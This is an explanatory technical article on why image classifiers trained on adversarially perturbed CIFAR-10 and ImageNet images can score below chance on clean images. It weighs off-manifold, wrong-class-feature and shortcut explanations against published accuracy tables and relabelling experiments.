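# Why image classifiers trained on adversarial examples can score below chance on clean images

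## Adversarial training images and the two explanations

A classifier trained only on adversarial examples can score below chance on ordinary images. Adversarial examples are images changed so slightly that people barely notice, but a trained classifier gets them wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 network on adversarial versions of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 94.56% to 6.25%, where guessing gives 10%. Every perturbed image kept its correct label, so a picture that still looked like a dog to a person was still labeled "dog". The network fitted these training images almost perfectly but failed on the unperturbed originals of the same photographs.

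There are two main explanations for poor accuracy on clean images after training on adversarial ones. The first is that perturbed images lie outside the region of natural images, so what a network learns from them doesn't apply to ordinary photographs. The second is that the perturbations carry real features of another class, such as cat features in a dog photograph, which the network then learns to label "dog". A third possibility is that the perturbations are arbitrary marks that happen to indicate the label. The question is still open, and Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) write in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* that this whole family of data manipulations lacks convincing explanations. Telling the three apart requires knowing how the perturbations are made and what a score below chance implies.

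### Making a perturbation

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in all. A classifier turns these numbers into a probability for each class. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the classifier gives the correct label y of image x a low probability. The direction of each adjustment comes from the gradient, which lists how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. An attack instead keeps the parameters fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and uses it to change the image.

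The perturbation budget, ε, limits how far the image may change. The usual value is 8/255, which lets each of the 3,072 numbers move up or down by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. Changes this small can greatly affect a network's output. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), noted that the earliest work had found adversarial versions of some photographs that the eye could not tell from the originals. The same altered image also often fooled classifiers with other architectures or training data, which suggests that the perturbation acts on something several networks have in common.

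The standard way of finding a perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field. One round of it goes

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only its direction, up or down, for each pixel value, and α is a small step size. The projection Π brings any value that exceeds the budget back within it. Repeating the round many times raises the loss while keeping the image within ε of the original. Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses hardly varied, so they regard PGD as about the strongest attack that uses only gradients.

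An attacker has to decide what the steps should achieve. The untargeted objective is to make the classifier wrong in any way at all, by maximising the loss on the true label:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all perturbations δ within the budget.

The class-targeted objective fixes the destination as well. Let g be a rule that assigns to each class a different one, with no two classes sharing a destination: dog to cat, say, and cat to horse. The attack then minimises the loss on the chosen wrong label, so the steps run down the gradient where the untargeted attack runs up it:

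minimise L(θ, x + δ, g(y)) over all perturbations δ within the budget.

An untargeted attack pushes each image toward whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, so one dog photograph may end up as "cat" and the next as "deer". Class-targeted attacks push every dog toward "cat", which makes them useful for diagnosis because an experimenter knows in advance which other class each perturbation should resemble.

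### The poisoned set, and how it differs from adversarial training

Fowl and colleagues first trained a network, which they call the crafting model, on clean images. They computed every perturbation against this model, using 250 PGD steps per image, and kept the original, correct labels. They then trained a second network, the victim model, from random parameters on this fixed set of perturbed images in the ordinary way. The collapse occurred even when the victim had a different architecture from the crafting model. Fowl and colleagues named the procedure adversarial poisoning.

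This work belongs to a line of research on making published photographs useless to anyone who scrapes them for training. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) records many names for the idea, including unlearnable examples, availability attacks and delusive attacks. The direct approach would be to choose perturbations that make a network trained on the perturbed images do as badly as possible on clean ones. For deep networks this is computationally infeasible, because each small improvement to the perturbations would require tracing its effects through an entire training run. Fowl and colleagues instead used the plain attack objectives given above, which involve only a crafting model that has already been trained. These objectives contain no term for a network trained later on the images or for its accuracy on clean images, so the collapse in that accuracy is a by-product of the attack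 and needs an explanation.

Not every adversarial example works as a poison. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* repeats an earlier finding by Huang and colleagues (2021) that ordinary examples made with 20 PGD steps do not mislead networks in this way during training. Fowl and colleagues, however, reported that many attacks and settings produced effective poisons, and that PGD worked best. Their recipe was stronger than the 20-step one, and it also applied random alterations like those victims use in training, so that the perturbations would survive them. Attack strength may explain the disagreement, but the two reports do not establish whether it does.

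The procedure is easy to confuse with adversarial training, a defence that also feeds a network adversarial examples with correct labels and that produces usable classifiers. Mądry and colleagues wrote the defence as a problem with two layers:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum depends on the current θ, so the perturbation added to each photograph changes as the network trains. If the network starts to rely on a faint pattern, the next round of perturbations reverses that pattern, and the network has to use features that the perturbation budget is too small to reverse. The perturbations in a poisoned set are computed from another network's parameters and never change, so a victim network can rely on any regularity in them throughout training. Adversarial training on the poisoned images adds perturbations that do change, and in Fowl and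 colleagues' test with class-targeted poisons, it brought the victim's clean accuracy back to 83.01%.

### Robust and non-robust features

The wrong-class-feature explanation depends on what counts as a feature. The usual definitions come from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that takes an image and returns a number, with its values shifted and scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. A feature need not correspond to anything a person could name. They consider two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and the extension to more classes is straightforward.

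- A feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] is positive, where E is the average over natural images and their labels. The number then tends to have the same sign as the label.
- A useful feature is robust if E[min y·f(x + δ)] is also positive, where the minimum runs over every perturbation within the budget. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, calls this quantity the feature's robust usefulness.
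- A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. It predicts the class on natural images, but a small perturbation can cancel or reverse it.

Suppose cat photographs have a certain fine texture that is, on average, one brightness step out of 255 stronger than in dog photographs. Added up over thousands of pixel values, this small difference can predict the class quite well. A perturbation of up to eight steps is more than enough to remove the texture from a cat photograph or add it to a dog photograph, but it can't remove the outline of a pointed ear against the sky, which may have a contrast of a hundred steps. Ordinary training doesn't favour the ear because, as Ilyas and colleagues point out, minimising the loss rewards features for being useful, whether or not they are robust.

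Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects that under this definition every data distribution has non-robust features, and that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the natural data. For example, we can construct one by adding to the ear feature a term that equals zero on every natural image but grows steeply once the pixels leave the natural range. The sum is useful because it equals the ear feature on natural images. It is also easy to flip, but flipping it adds nothing to the image that belongs to another class. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their formal definition admits combinations of this general kind, and they rely on their experiments to exclude them.

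Both explanations are compatible with the claim that the attack exploits a non-robust feature. The wrong-class-feature explanation depends on the stronger claim that the pattern an attack adds to a dog photograph would help to recognise cats in clean photographs.

### The natural-image manifold

Almost every way of setting an image's 3,072 pixel values gives something like television static. Photographs of recognisable things occupy a thin region of the space of possible images, and turning the object or changing the light moves the image within that region. Researchers call the region the natural-image manifold, after the mathematical term for a surface that may curve but looks flat from close up. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the natural images of one CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 20 dimensions.

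If that is roughly right, leaving the manifold is very easy. On average, only 20/3,072 of the squared length of a random step, about 0.65%, lies along any given set of 20 dimensions, and the rest lies outside them. Random camera noise also moves a photograph off the manifold. An explanation based on the manifold therefore needs a reason why adversarial departures do harm that other departures of the same size do not, or it must predict that they all do harm.

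### What a score below chance implies

Suppose a test has K classes with equally many images in each, and a classifier's answers have no connection with the true class. It may favour some answers over others. If it answers "class k" with probability qₖ, it is right on a fraction 1/K of those occasions, and its expected accuracy is

q₁/K + q₂/K + … + q_K/K = 1/K,

because the probabilities add up to one. A classifier that gives the same answer to every image scores exactly 1/K, since it gets one class entirely right and the others entirely wrong. For CIFAR-10 both come to 10%. A network that has learned nothing of use, or that has broken down and calls everything a frog, should land there.

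Accuracy on a small test set can land far from this figure by luck. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide for psychiatric brain imaging, cites two-class accuracies as high as 70% on small data sets whose labels carried no information. But CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the accuracy of random guessing would have a standard deviation of only about 0.3 percentage points around 10%. A score of 6.25% is about twelve standard deviations below that. The victim's answers must therefore depend on the true class in a way that makes the right answer less likely than chance.

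*The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) shows how this can happen with a small example from brain imaging. In an experiment with four runs, a measurement is always 10 on the first trial and 20 on the second, whatever the condition. Condition A comes first in two of the runs, and condition B in the other two. A classifier trains on three runs and predicts the fourth. If the held-out run has A first, then two of the three training runs have B first, so the classifier learns that 10 means B and gets both held-out trials wrong. The same happens whichever run is left out, so the accuracy is 0%, although the two conditions do not differ at all. The accuracy is this low because the regularity in the training data reverses in the test data. If the regularity had only disappeared, the accuracy would have been 50%.

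A victim that gave systematically wrong answers on 37.5% of the test images and guessed on the rest would score exactly 6.25%. So the accuracy figure shows that some of the errors are systematic, but it doesn't show that most of them are, or which wrong answers replace the right ones.

### Three explanations and their predictions

The off-manifold explanation starts from what Fowl and colleagues describe as a popular belief, that adversarial examples lie off the natural-image manifold. A victim trained only on such images places its decision boundaries, the surfaces where its answer switches from one class to another, to suit that outlying region. Nothing in its training constrains what it does with clean images. This accounts for the victim's failure on the clean originals of its own training photographs without assuming anything about what the perturbations contain. Fowl and colleagues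 left some room for this explanation in the abstract of their workshop paper, *Adversarial Examples Make Stronger Poisons* (2021), which describes adversarial and clean examples as so different for a network that learning on one is useless for the other.

The explanation accounts less well for a score under 10%. A classifier that is unprepared for clean images should give answers unrelated to the true class, or do somewhat better than that, since the dog is plainly visible in both versions of the photograph. Tilted class boundaries could push the score below chance if removing the perturbation moved images out of their own class, but this would not explain why the errors follow the classes the attack targeted.

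According to the wrong-class-feature explanation, the victim learns real features of natural images but associates them with the wrong label. For example, a class-targeted attack might push dogs towards "cat". The perturbed dogs contain non-robust cat features but are labelled "dog", so the victim learns that these features mean "dog". Clean cats have the same features, so the victim classifies them as dogs. Nakkiran derives the general rule from a relabelling result of Ilyas and colleagues. The classes are numbered in a circle, and the attack pushes every image of class Y towards class Y + 1. If training on these images with the labels Y + 1 teaches a network to classify clean images correctly, then training on the same images with their original labels Y must teach it to classify clean images of class Y as Y − 1, because only the class names have changed.

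On this account, training on images from an untargeted attack also leads to below-chance accuracy, though the pattern is less tidy. The attack adds cat features to photographs of dogs, deer and frogs but suppresses them in photographs of cats, so across the poisoned set cat features appear with every label except "cat".

A perturbed dog image still has the robust features of a dog, and in the poisoned set these still go with the correct label. For a classifier trained on this set, the robust features of a clean cat image therefore favour "cat", while the non-robust features favour "dog". Accuracy falls below chance only if the non-robust features carry more weight, which has to be tested by experiment.

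Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, proposed the third explanation, that the perturbations act as shortcuts. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training set but doesn't help on later images. For example, a network that recognises cows by the grass around them can fail on a cow on a beach. They took perturbations from several kinds of poison, including adversarial examples, gave each the label of the image it came from, and found that a linear model, one of the simplest classifiers, could fit more than 90% of them. A classifier trained on the poisoned images may therefore learn to predict the label from the perturbation and neglect the photograph, which doesn't help on clean images because they have no perturbation. The perturbations need not resemble any class, and arbitrary patterns would work as well if images with the same label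 had similar patterns.

The shortcut and wrong-class-feature explanations are closely related, because wrong-class features are also patterns that predict the training label without helping on clean images. The explanations differ in what happens when the perturbation is removed. An arbitrary code doesn't appear in clean photographs, so the victim is left without guidance, whereas cat features do appear in clean photographs of cats and mislead the victim.

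A real perturbation may well be a mixture. Nakkiran describes the gradient that PGD follows as the sum of a part along the manifold, which adds features of the target class, and a random part pointing off the manifold. When an attack turns a dog into an aeroplane, the first part might make the picture slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise separates adversarial examples that use features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's parameters. The two explanations then disagree about which part causes the below-chance accuracy. The table shows what each explanation predicts if its part is the only cause.

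| | Off-manifold | Wrong-class features | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Low, around chance; below it only with a further assumption | Below chance, if the foreign features outweigh the visible object | Around chance |
| Pattern of errors | No link to the classes at which the attack aimed | Follows the attack in reverse: if dogs were pushed towards "cat", clean cats become "dog" | No link to those classes; answers may pile up in a few classes |
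| Relabelling each image with the class the attack reached | Accuracy stays low | Accuracy largely recovers | Accuracy stays low |
| Perturbations without class features | Collapse, if they take images equally far off the manifold | No collapse | Collapse if they predict the label, otherwise none |

Relabelling gives the cleanest comparison because it changes no pixels. The images stay exactly as far from the manifold, so a large recovery could not come from moving them closer. The bottom row is harder to interpret. If meaningless perturbations can make a victim model collapse, wrong-class features are not the only possible cause of a collapse, but they could still be the cause when the perturbations come from PGD.

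## How low clean accuracy falls and which errors replace the right answers

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

Fowl and colleagues ran their main experiment on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. Their crafting model was a ResNet-18 trained for 40 epochs, or passes through the training set. They trained victim models with five different architectures for 100 epochs each. The attack used no information about the victim's architecture, starting parameters or training schedule. The table gives accuracies in percent.

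| Victim | Clean test images, after clean training | Clean test images, untargeted poisons | Clean test images, class-targeted poisons | The untargeted poisons themselves | Clean originals of those poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 92.24 | 10.98 | 7.03 | 99.95 | 10.98 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.56 | 6.25 | 7.25 | 99.99 | 6.16 |
| GoogLeNet | 94.68 | 7.03 | 7.08 | 99.99 | 6.80 |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.90 | 7.16 | 6.22 | 99.99 | 7.06 |
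| MobileNetV2 | 92.31 | 6.11 | 7.15 | 99.94 | 6.15 |

Random guessing would score 10% on the test images, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. With untargeted poisons, four of the five victim models score at least nine standard errors below chance, and VGG19 scores about three above it. With class-targeted poisons, all five score at least nine standard errors below chance.

This calculation rules out guessing image by image, but a network could also score below 10% by accident if it sorted the clean images perfectly into ten groups and then attached the ten class names in random order. On average one name would be right, so the expected accuracy is still 10%, but about 37% of such networks would get every name wrong and score 0%. Agreement among the five victims doesn't fully rule this out, because they all trained on the same perturbed images, which could have led them all to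 the same arbitrary naming. To rule it out, we need to know whether the wrong names are the ones we would expect from the attack.

The untargeted figures also have a selection problem. Fowl and colleagues write in their appendix that some untargeted poisons work much worse than others, probably because a perturbation's random starting point affects which class the image ends up in. The figures they print come from one of their better sets, so 6.25% may be lower than is typical for the method. They describe the class-targeted attack as more stable, so its results are better evidence that accuracy falls below chance.

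Scores this low are unusual even for methods designed to ruin training. In Fowl and colleagues' comparison on ResNet-18, four earlier methods left victims with between 19.85% and 84.24% accuracy. Zhu and colleagues later built a stronger poison, which makes images with the same label look alike to a network, and it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 9.95%. When they varied the perturbation budget from 4/255 to 16/255, accuracy stayed near chance, between 9.83% and 10.49%. A poison that only stops the victim from learning about the classes should have this effect. For accuracy to settle at 6% or 7%, the victim has to learn something about the classes and apply it wrongly.

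### The clean originals of the training images

The victims misclassify most of their own training photographs once the perturbation is removed. The ResNet-18 victim classifies 99.99% of the poisoned images correctly but only 6.16% of the same photographs without the perturbation, about the same as its accuracy on photographs it has never seen. Overfitting alone doesn't explain this, because a network that memorises its training photographs still recognises them.

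The near-perfect fit to the training set also shows that training did not break down, whereas some earlier poisons aim to stop a network from learning from the images at all. Fowl and colleagues point out that the clean photographs are adversarial examples for the victim. Each lies within 8/255 of an image that the victim almost always classifies correctly, and subtracting the perturbation usually makes the answer wrong.

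The visible object is the same in both versions, so the victim's correct answers on the training set depend heavily on the perturbations. All three explanations predict this, but they differ on why the victim misclassifies clean photographs more often than random guessing would.

### What the collapse depends on

Fowl and colleagues varied one part of the method at a time. Unless the table lists a different setting, the attack is untargeted PGD with 250 steps and a budget of 8/255, computed against a ResNet-18.

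| Change to the recipe | Clean accuracy of the ResNet-18 victim (%) | Range over the five victims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 | 6.11 to 10.98 |
| 100 steps | 9.87 | 9.87 to 16.06 |
| 50 steps | 16.53 | 15.29 to 25.10 |
| Budget of 4/255 | 40.14 | 33.99 to 52.97 |
| Budget of 4/255, class-targeted | 23.79 | 20.53 to 28.49 |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 48.40 | 19.25 to 59.82 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 76.35 | 47.50 to 76.35 |
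| Feature explosion | 83.26 | 78.53 to 83.26 |
| ResNet-50 as crafting model | 9.71 | 6.82 to 17.86 |
| Small convolutional network as crafting model | 10.05 | 7.95 to 15.43 |
| MobileNetV2 as crafting model | 12.42 | 9.60 to 21.66 |
| VGG19 as crafting model | 18.53 | 17.59 to 23.77 |

Large losses of accuracy are common in this table, but scores below chance are rare. With 100 steps, the ResNet-18 victim is at chance and the other four are above it. Only six of the 25 combinations of crafting model and victim score clearly below 10%, and four of those six use ResNet-18 as the crafting model. Some other choices make little difference. The ResNet-18 victim scored 6.17% when Fowl and colleagues replaced the PGD update with a variant of Adam, a common optimisation method, and 6.96% when they also left out the random image alterations they normally apply during crafting.

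Comparing the attacks is more informative, because all of them had the same budget. The fast gradient sign method takes a single full-size step, which moves nearly every pixel value by 8/255, the most the budget allows. The victim model trained on these images still reaches 76.35% accuracy. PGD takes 250 smaller steps and ends no farther from the original image, but it reduces accuracy to 6.25%. The direction of the perturbation therefore matters far more than its length, since the one-step attack should otherwise do at least as much harm as PGD.

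Feature explosion is a still weaker poison. This attack makes the crafting model's features, the numbers from which its last layer computes the answer, as large as possible. It moves the image towards something abnormal for the network without choosing a class, and models trained on the results still score around 80%. The Carlini-Wagner attack raises the score of the strongest wrong class, and its effect lies in between. In this table, the harmful perturbations come from attacks that push an image into another class, which the off-manifold explanation does not predict. The effect of these attacks also varies widely. Carlini-Wagner poisons left GoogLeNet with 19.25% accuracy and VGG19 with 59.82%, and the results don't explain the gap.

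Changing the perturbation budget is less useful for choosing between explanations. Halving it to 4/255 raises the ResNet-18 victim's clean accuracy to 40.14%, or to 23.79% with class-targeted poisons. A smaller perturbation leaves the image closer to the manifold, adds less of any foreign feature, and provides a weaker shortcut, so accuracy should recover under all three explanations.

Poisons made with a different architecture from the victim's can lower its clean accuracy more than poisons made with the same one. A VGG19 reaches 20.88% clean accuracy when trained on poisons made with another VGG19, but only 10.98% when they are made with a ResNet-18. For MobileNetV2, the figures are 9.60% and 6.11%. Networks with quite different designs learn whatever the ResNet-18 perturbations contain, so the poisons don't seem to depend on peculiarities of the crafting model's architecture.

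Very small networks lose little clean accuracy when trained on adversarial poisons. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer network on them and measured 55.78% on clean images, against 56.15% after clean training. A three-layer network lost about one percentage point. LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, fell from 80.68% to 31.38%. The poisoned images were the same for every network, so perturbed pixels don't by themselves make a training set useless for clean images. The network must also be able to detect the pattern in the perturbation.

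### ImageNet and the number of classes

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so chance accuracy is 0.1%. Fowl and colleagues' ResNet-18 models scored 66.56% when trained on clean images. Training on untargeted poisons at 8/255 reduced this to 36.63%, and training on class-targeted poisons reduced it to 1.45%. At 4/255 the figures were 45.07% and 3.57%. Even the lowest accuracy, 1.45%, is more than fourteen times chance.

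With so many classes, a score above chance says little about whether the errors are systematic. Suppose a victim recognises a share r of the clean images, gives systematically wrong answers on a share s, and guesses among K classes on the rest. Its accuracy is

r + (1 − r − s)/K,

which is below 1/K only if s is greater than (K − 1) times r. On CIFAR-10, the misled images must outnumber the recognised ones by more than nine to one. On ImageNet the ratio is 999 to one, so a victim that is misled on 98.5% of the images and recognises the other 1.5% still scores well above chance.

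By the same formula, different patterns of error can produce the CIFAR-10 accuracy of 6.25%. The victim could be misled on 37.5% of the images and guess on the others, as in the earlier case, or it could never guess, recognise 6.25% of the images and be misled on the rest.

Fowl and colleagues hypothesize that the untargeted attack gave a weak result because, with 1,000 classes to choose from, such attacks push images into relatively few of them. Suppose images of hens, robins and ducks all move towards "ostrich". Ostrich features then appear in training images with many different labels, so they don't help predict any one label, and the victim model learns from the visible bird instead. A class-targeted attack assigns each label its own wrong class, which makes the added features useful for fitting the training set. The hypothesis fits their observation that a successful untargeted attack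 on CIFAR-10 spread its images widely across the ten classes.

Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, tested the choice of target more directly, though in a different setting. Both the victim models and the crafting model were adversarially trained, and the perturbation budget was 32/255. They compared five rules for choosing the class towards which an image moves. Three had little effect: a random class for each image, the class that the crafting model rated least likely, and the wrong class that it rated most likely. The other two rules sent every image of a class to the same other class, with a different destination for each class. These reduced the victims' accuracy on attacked test images from about 50% to between 30% and 35%. An untargeted attack resembles the "most likely wrong class" rule, so this result supports the ImageNet hypothesis.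 But scattered targets don't always make a poison ineffective, since untargeted attacks work on CIFAR-10 under ordinary training.

On ImageNet, changing only which class the perturbations target, with the same perturbation budget, shifts accuracy by 35 percentage points. The off-manifold explanation doesn't account for this shift. The other two do, because a consistent choice of target produces a consistent pattern for each label, whether or not that pattern is meaningful on clean images.

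### Why 20 PGD steps failed as a poison

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion about adversarial examples in *Unlearnable Examples*, a few months before Fowl and colleagues. They also used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 crafting model and a budget of 8/255, but only 20 PGD steps. Networks trained on these images still learned to classify clean ones. When Huang and colleagues instead computed one adversarial perturbation per class and added it to every image in that class, clean accuracy never rose above 50% and fell later in training.

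They attributed the difference to how the perturbations correlate with the labels. A network can learn the label from a perturbation shared by a whole class, whereas perturbations computed separately for each image have no explicit connection with it. This can't be right as a general account, because Fowl and colleagues also computed a separate perturbation for each image, and the accuracy of the networks trained on those images still collapsed. Two perturbations can differ at every pixel and still contain the same kind of texture.

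*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* attributes the disagreement to the number of steps. Fowl and colleagues' results fit this explanation, with clean accuracy of 6.25% after 250 steps, 9.87% after 100 and 16.53% after 50. Their series stops at 50, however, and the one-step attack left accuracy at 76.35%. A 20-step attack should fall between these last two figures, but they don't show that it would be harmless. The disagreement may also be partly due to training length, which was 60 epochs for Huang and colleagues' victim models and 100 for Fowl and colleagues', or to the poisons, since untargeted ones vary a good deal from one set to the next. An experiment that changed only the number of steps, from 250 to 20, would settle whether it explains the disagreement.

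If the number of steps is the cause, the extra steps probably work by changing the content of the perturbation. Huang and colleagues give a step size of a tenth of the budget for their own kind of noise, and at that size 20 steps are enough to move a pixel value to the limit and back. Twenty steps are also normally enough to make an undefended classifier wrong on nearly every image, so fooling the crafting model is not the same as poisoning a victim. PGD keeps raising the loss after the answer has become wrong, so the later steps may add more evidence for the other class. That would fit the wrong-class-feature explanation, but further steps could equally make a meaningless pattern more regular.

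### Re-runs from 2026

Two papers from 2026 repeated adversarial poisoning on CIFAR-10, and neither reported accuracy below chance. Zhu and colleagues measured 11.21% on ResNet-18, which is four standard errors above the 10% expected by chance, and between 11.28% and 11.80% on three other deep convolutional networks. On ViT-B, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of small patches, accuracy was 24.21%, compared with 90.92% after clean training.

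*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* used the code released by Fowl and colleagues, with the class-targeted version of the attack. Its ResNet-18 victim scored 19.11%, compared with 7.25% in the original paper. Accuracy depended heavily on the victim's training routine. It was 19.11% with random flips and crops, 35.90% without them, and 11.64% with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another.

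The collapse replicates in both papers, with losses of more than 70 points under common training settings, but whether accuracy falls below chance depends on details. The three studies used different learning rates and training schedules, and no one has isolated which difference matters. Errors aren't necessarily random at a score of 11% or even 19%. By the formula above, a victim with 19.11% accuracy could be misled on as much as 81% of the images. But these scores alone are no reason to prefer the wrong-class-feature explanation over the other two.

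A related attack, self-ensemble protection, did push accuracy below chance in the same re-run. Chen and colleagues published this method in 2022. It builds perturbations from several snapshots of the crafting model saved during training. The ResNet-18 victim scored 8.94% on clean images, about 3.5 standard errors below the 10% expected by chance. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* cites the method as a case in which the victim maps one class to another, and warns that low accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the victim has learned no features. It therefore rates a poison as better the closer the victim's accuracy is to 10%, whereas Fowl and colleagues looked for the lowest accuracy they could get.

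### Which classes the victims confuse

The class-targeted attack makes the errors easy to check. On CIFAR-10, Fowl and colleagues perturbed the images in each class i towards class i + 3, wrapping round after class 9. For example, they pushed cats (class 3) towards "frog" (class 6) and frogs towards "truck" (class 9), but kept the original labels.

The wrong-class-feature explanation predicts that the victim will reverse each of these moves, classifying clean aeroplanes as horses, cars as ships, birds as trucks, cats as aeroplanes, deer as cars, dogs as birds, frogs as cats, horses as deer, ships as dogs and trucks as frogs.

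Most of these mistakes would be unusual for an ordinary classifier. Networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 images tend to confuse cats with dogs, cars with trucks, and aeroplanes with ships. They sometimes mistake a horse for a deer or a frog for a cat, so those two errors alone would be weak evidence that the perturbations were responsible. But a victim that labels aeroplanes as horses and ships as dogs almost certainly learned these errors from the perturbations.

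Fowl and colleagues compared the crafting model's answers on the perturbed images with the victim's answers on clean test images, using heatmaps that show how often images of each true class receive each answer. They report that the victims "confuse exactly the same classes as the crafting network". The direction is reversed, as the wrong-class-feature explanation requires. If the crafting model mistakes perturbed images of class A for class B, the victim mistakes clean images of class B for class A.

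There are 3,628,800 ways to attach ten names to ten classes, so an arbitrary naming would be very unlikely to match the one that the attack predicts. The result also counts against the pure shortcut explanation. An arbitrary code for "cat" would be no more common in clean frogs than in clean ships, so the classifier would have no special tendency to call frogs cats.

The off-manifold explanation could use distances between images to explain why clean frogs are classified as cats, but only by adopting the main claim of the wrong-class-feature explanation, that the perturbation makes a cat resemble natural frogs in some respect that networks use. The attack moved the training cats towards the frogs and the training frogs towards the trucks, so a clean frog might lie nearer to the displaced cats than to the displaced frogs. On this argument, the victim would classify the frog as a cat without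 having learned any frog features. This can't be true of distances between pixel values, because a change of 8/255 is small compared with the difference between two photographs. It could be true only in the victim's learned internal representation, where being near the frogs means sharing the patterns by which the victim tells frogs apart.

The heatmaps don't show how useful the added features are for classification. Suppose the attack gave cats a faint green tint, because many frogs sit on leaves. The victim would learn that the tint means "cat" and would call many clean frogs cats, although the tint is a poor way of recognising a frog. Such errors show that the tint is more common in clean frogs than in other clean images, but not that a network could learn to recognise frogs from it. Testing that requires training a network on the same perturbed cats with the label "frog".

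## Experiments that keep the images and change the labels

### Learning from the label the attack aimed at

If perturbed images of dogs contain real cat features, a network should be able to learn about cats from those images when they are labeled "cat". Ilyas and colleagues tested this in 2019. They trained a ResNet-50 on clean CIFAR-10 images, chose a target class t for each training image, and used 100 PGD steps to perturb the image so that the ResNet-50 would classify it as t. They then labeled each perturbed image t, so nearly all the training labels look wrong to a person. Finally, they trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

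The perturbations were small. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, each perturbation could have a length (the square root of the summed squares of its changes) of at most 0.5, with no separate limit on each pixel value. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation of that length changes each value by about 2.3 on a 0-to-255 scale.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. For the random-target set, they drew t at random for each photograph. For the fixed-target set, they used the next class in the dataset's numbering as the target, so they altered all bird photographs towards "cat" and all cat photographs towards "deer". They repeated both experiments on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "insect".

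| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, true labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, random targets as labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets as labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

If off-manifold images taught networks nothing that applied to clean ones, accuracy should have stayed near 10% on CIFAR-10, whatever the labels.

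The result also holds on another test set and in other groups' replications. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the same ten classes, the random-target network scored 55% and the fixed-target network 44%. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) repeated the random-target experiment on ten groups of ImageNet classes and reached 74.5%. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* also replicates both versions.

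### Why fixed targets are the stricter test

In the random-target set, the visible object is unrelated to the label. Photographs labelled "cat" show all ten classes about equally often, so a network can predict the label only from the perturbation or by memorising each image.

In the fixed-target set, every image labelled "cat" shows a bird. The bird's outline survives the perturbation and predicts the label perfectly, so a network can fit the whole training set without using the perturbations. Such a network would label clean birds as cats and clean cats as deer, and would get almost every test image wrong. Clean accuracy was 43.7% even though learning from the visible objects pushes it towards zero. That is lower than the 63.3% from random targets but stronger evidence that the perturbations contain useful features.

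Random targets have a second weakness, which Goh (2019) measured in *Robust Feature Leakage*. A small perturbation can't reverse a robust feature, but it can shift it slightly, always towards the label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) give a simple example in *Discussion and Author Responses*. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can change it by 0.1. With random targets, the images labelled "cat" are half cats, at 1.1, and half dogs, at −0.9, so they average +0.1. The images labelled "dog" average −0.1. Before the attack, both averages were zero. A network can learn from this small difference that the feature indicates cats. That is also true of clean images, so the network can use the feature to classify them, and there the two classes differ by twenty times the shift the attack can make.

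With fixed targets, the same feature is misleading. If the attack pushes all dogs towards "cat" and all cats towards "dog", the feature is −0.9 in the images labelled "cat" and +0.9 in those labelled "dog". The nudge weakens this wrong association slightly but can't reverse it.

To measure the leakage in practice, Goh trained a linear model on only the ten features of a robust linear classifier and tested it on clean CIFAR-10 images. It scored 23.5% after training on the random-target set and 6.81% after training on the fixed-target set. The CIFAR-10 total to compare with the 23.5% is 63.3%, but Goh uses 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet result. After subtracting the 10% that guessing would score from both figures, leakage explains at least 13.5 of 53.3 points, or about a quarter. Goh calls this a weak lower bound, because a deep network could extract more from robust features than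 a linear model can. But Goh only required the features to withstand perturbations of length 0.25, half of what the attack used, so some of them might not count as robust at the full budget.

For the fixed-target set, Goh found no leakage and concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy.

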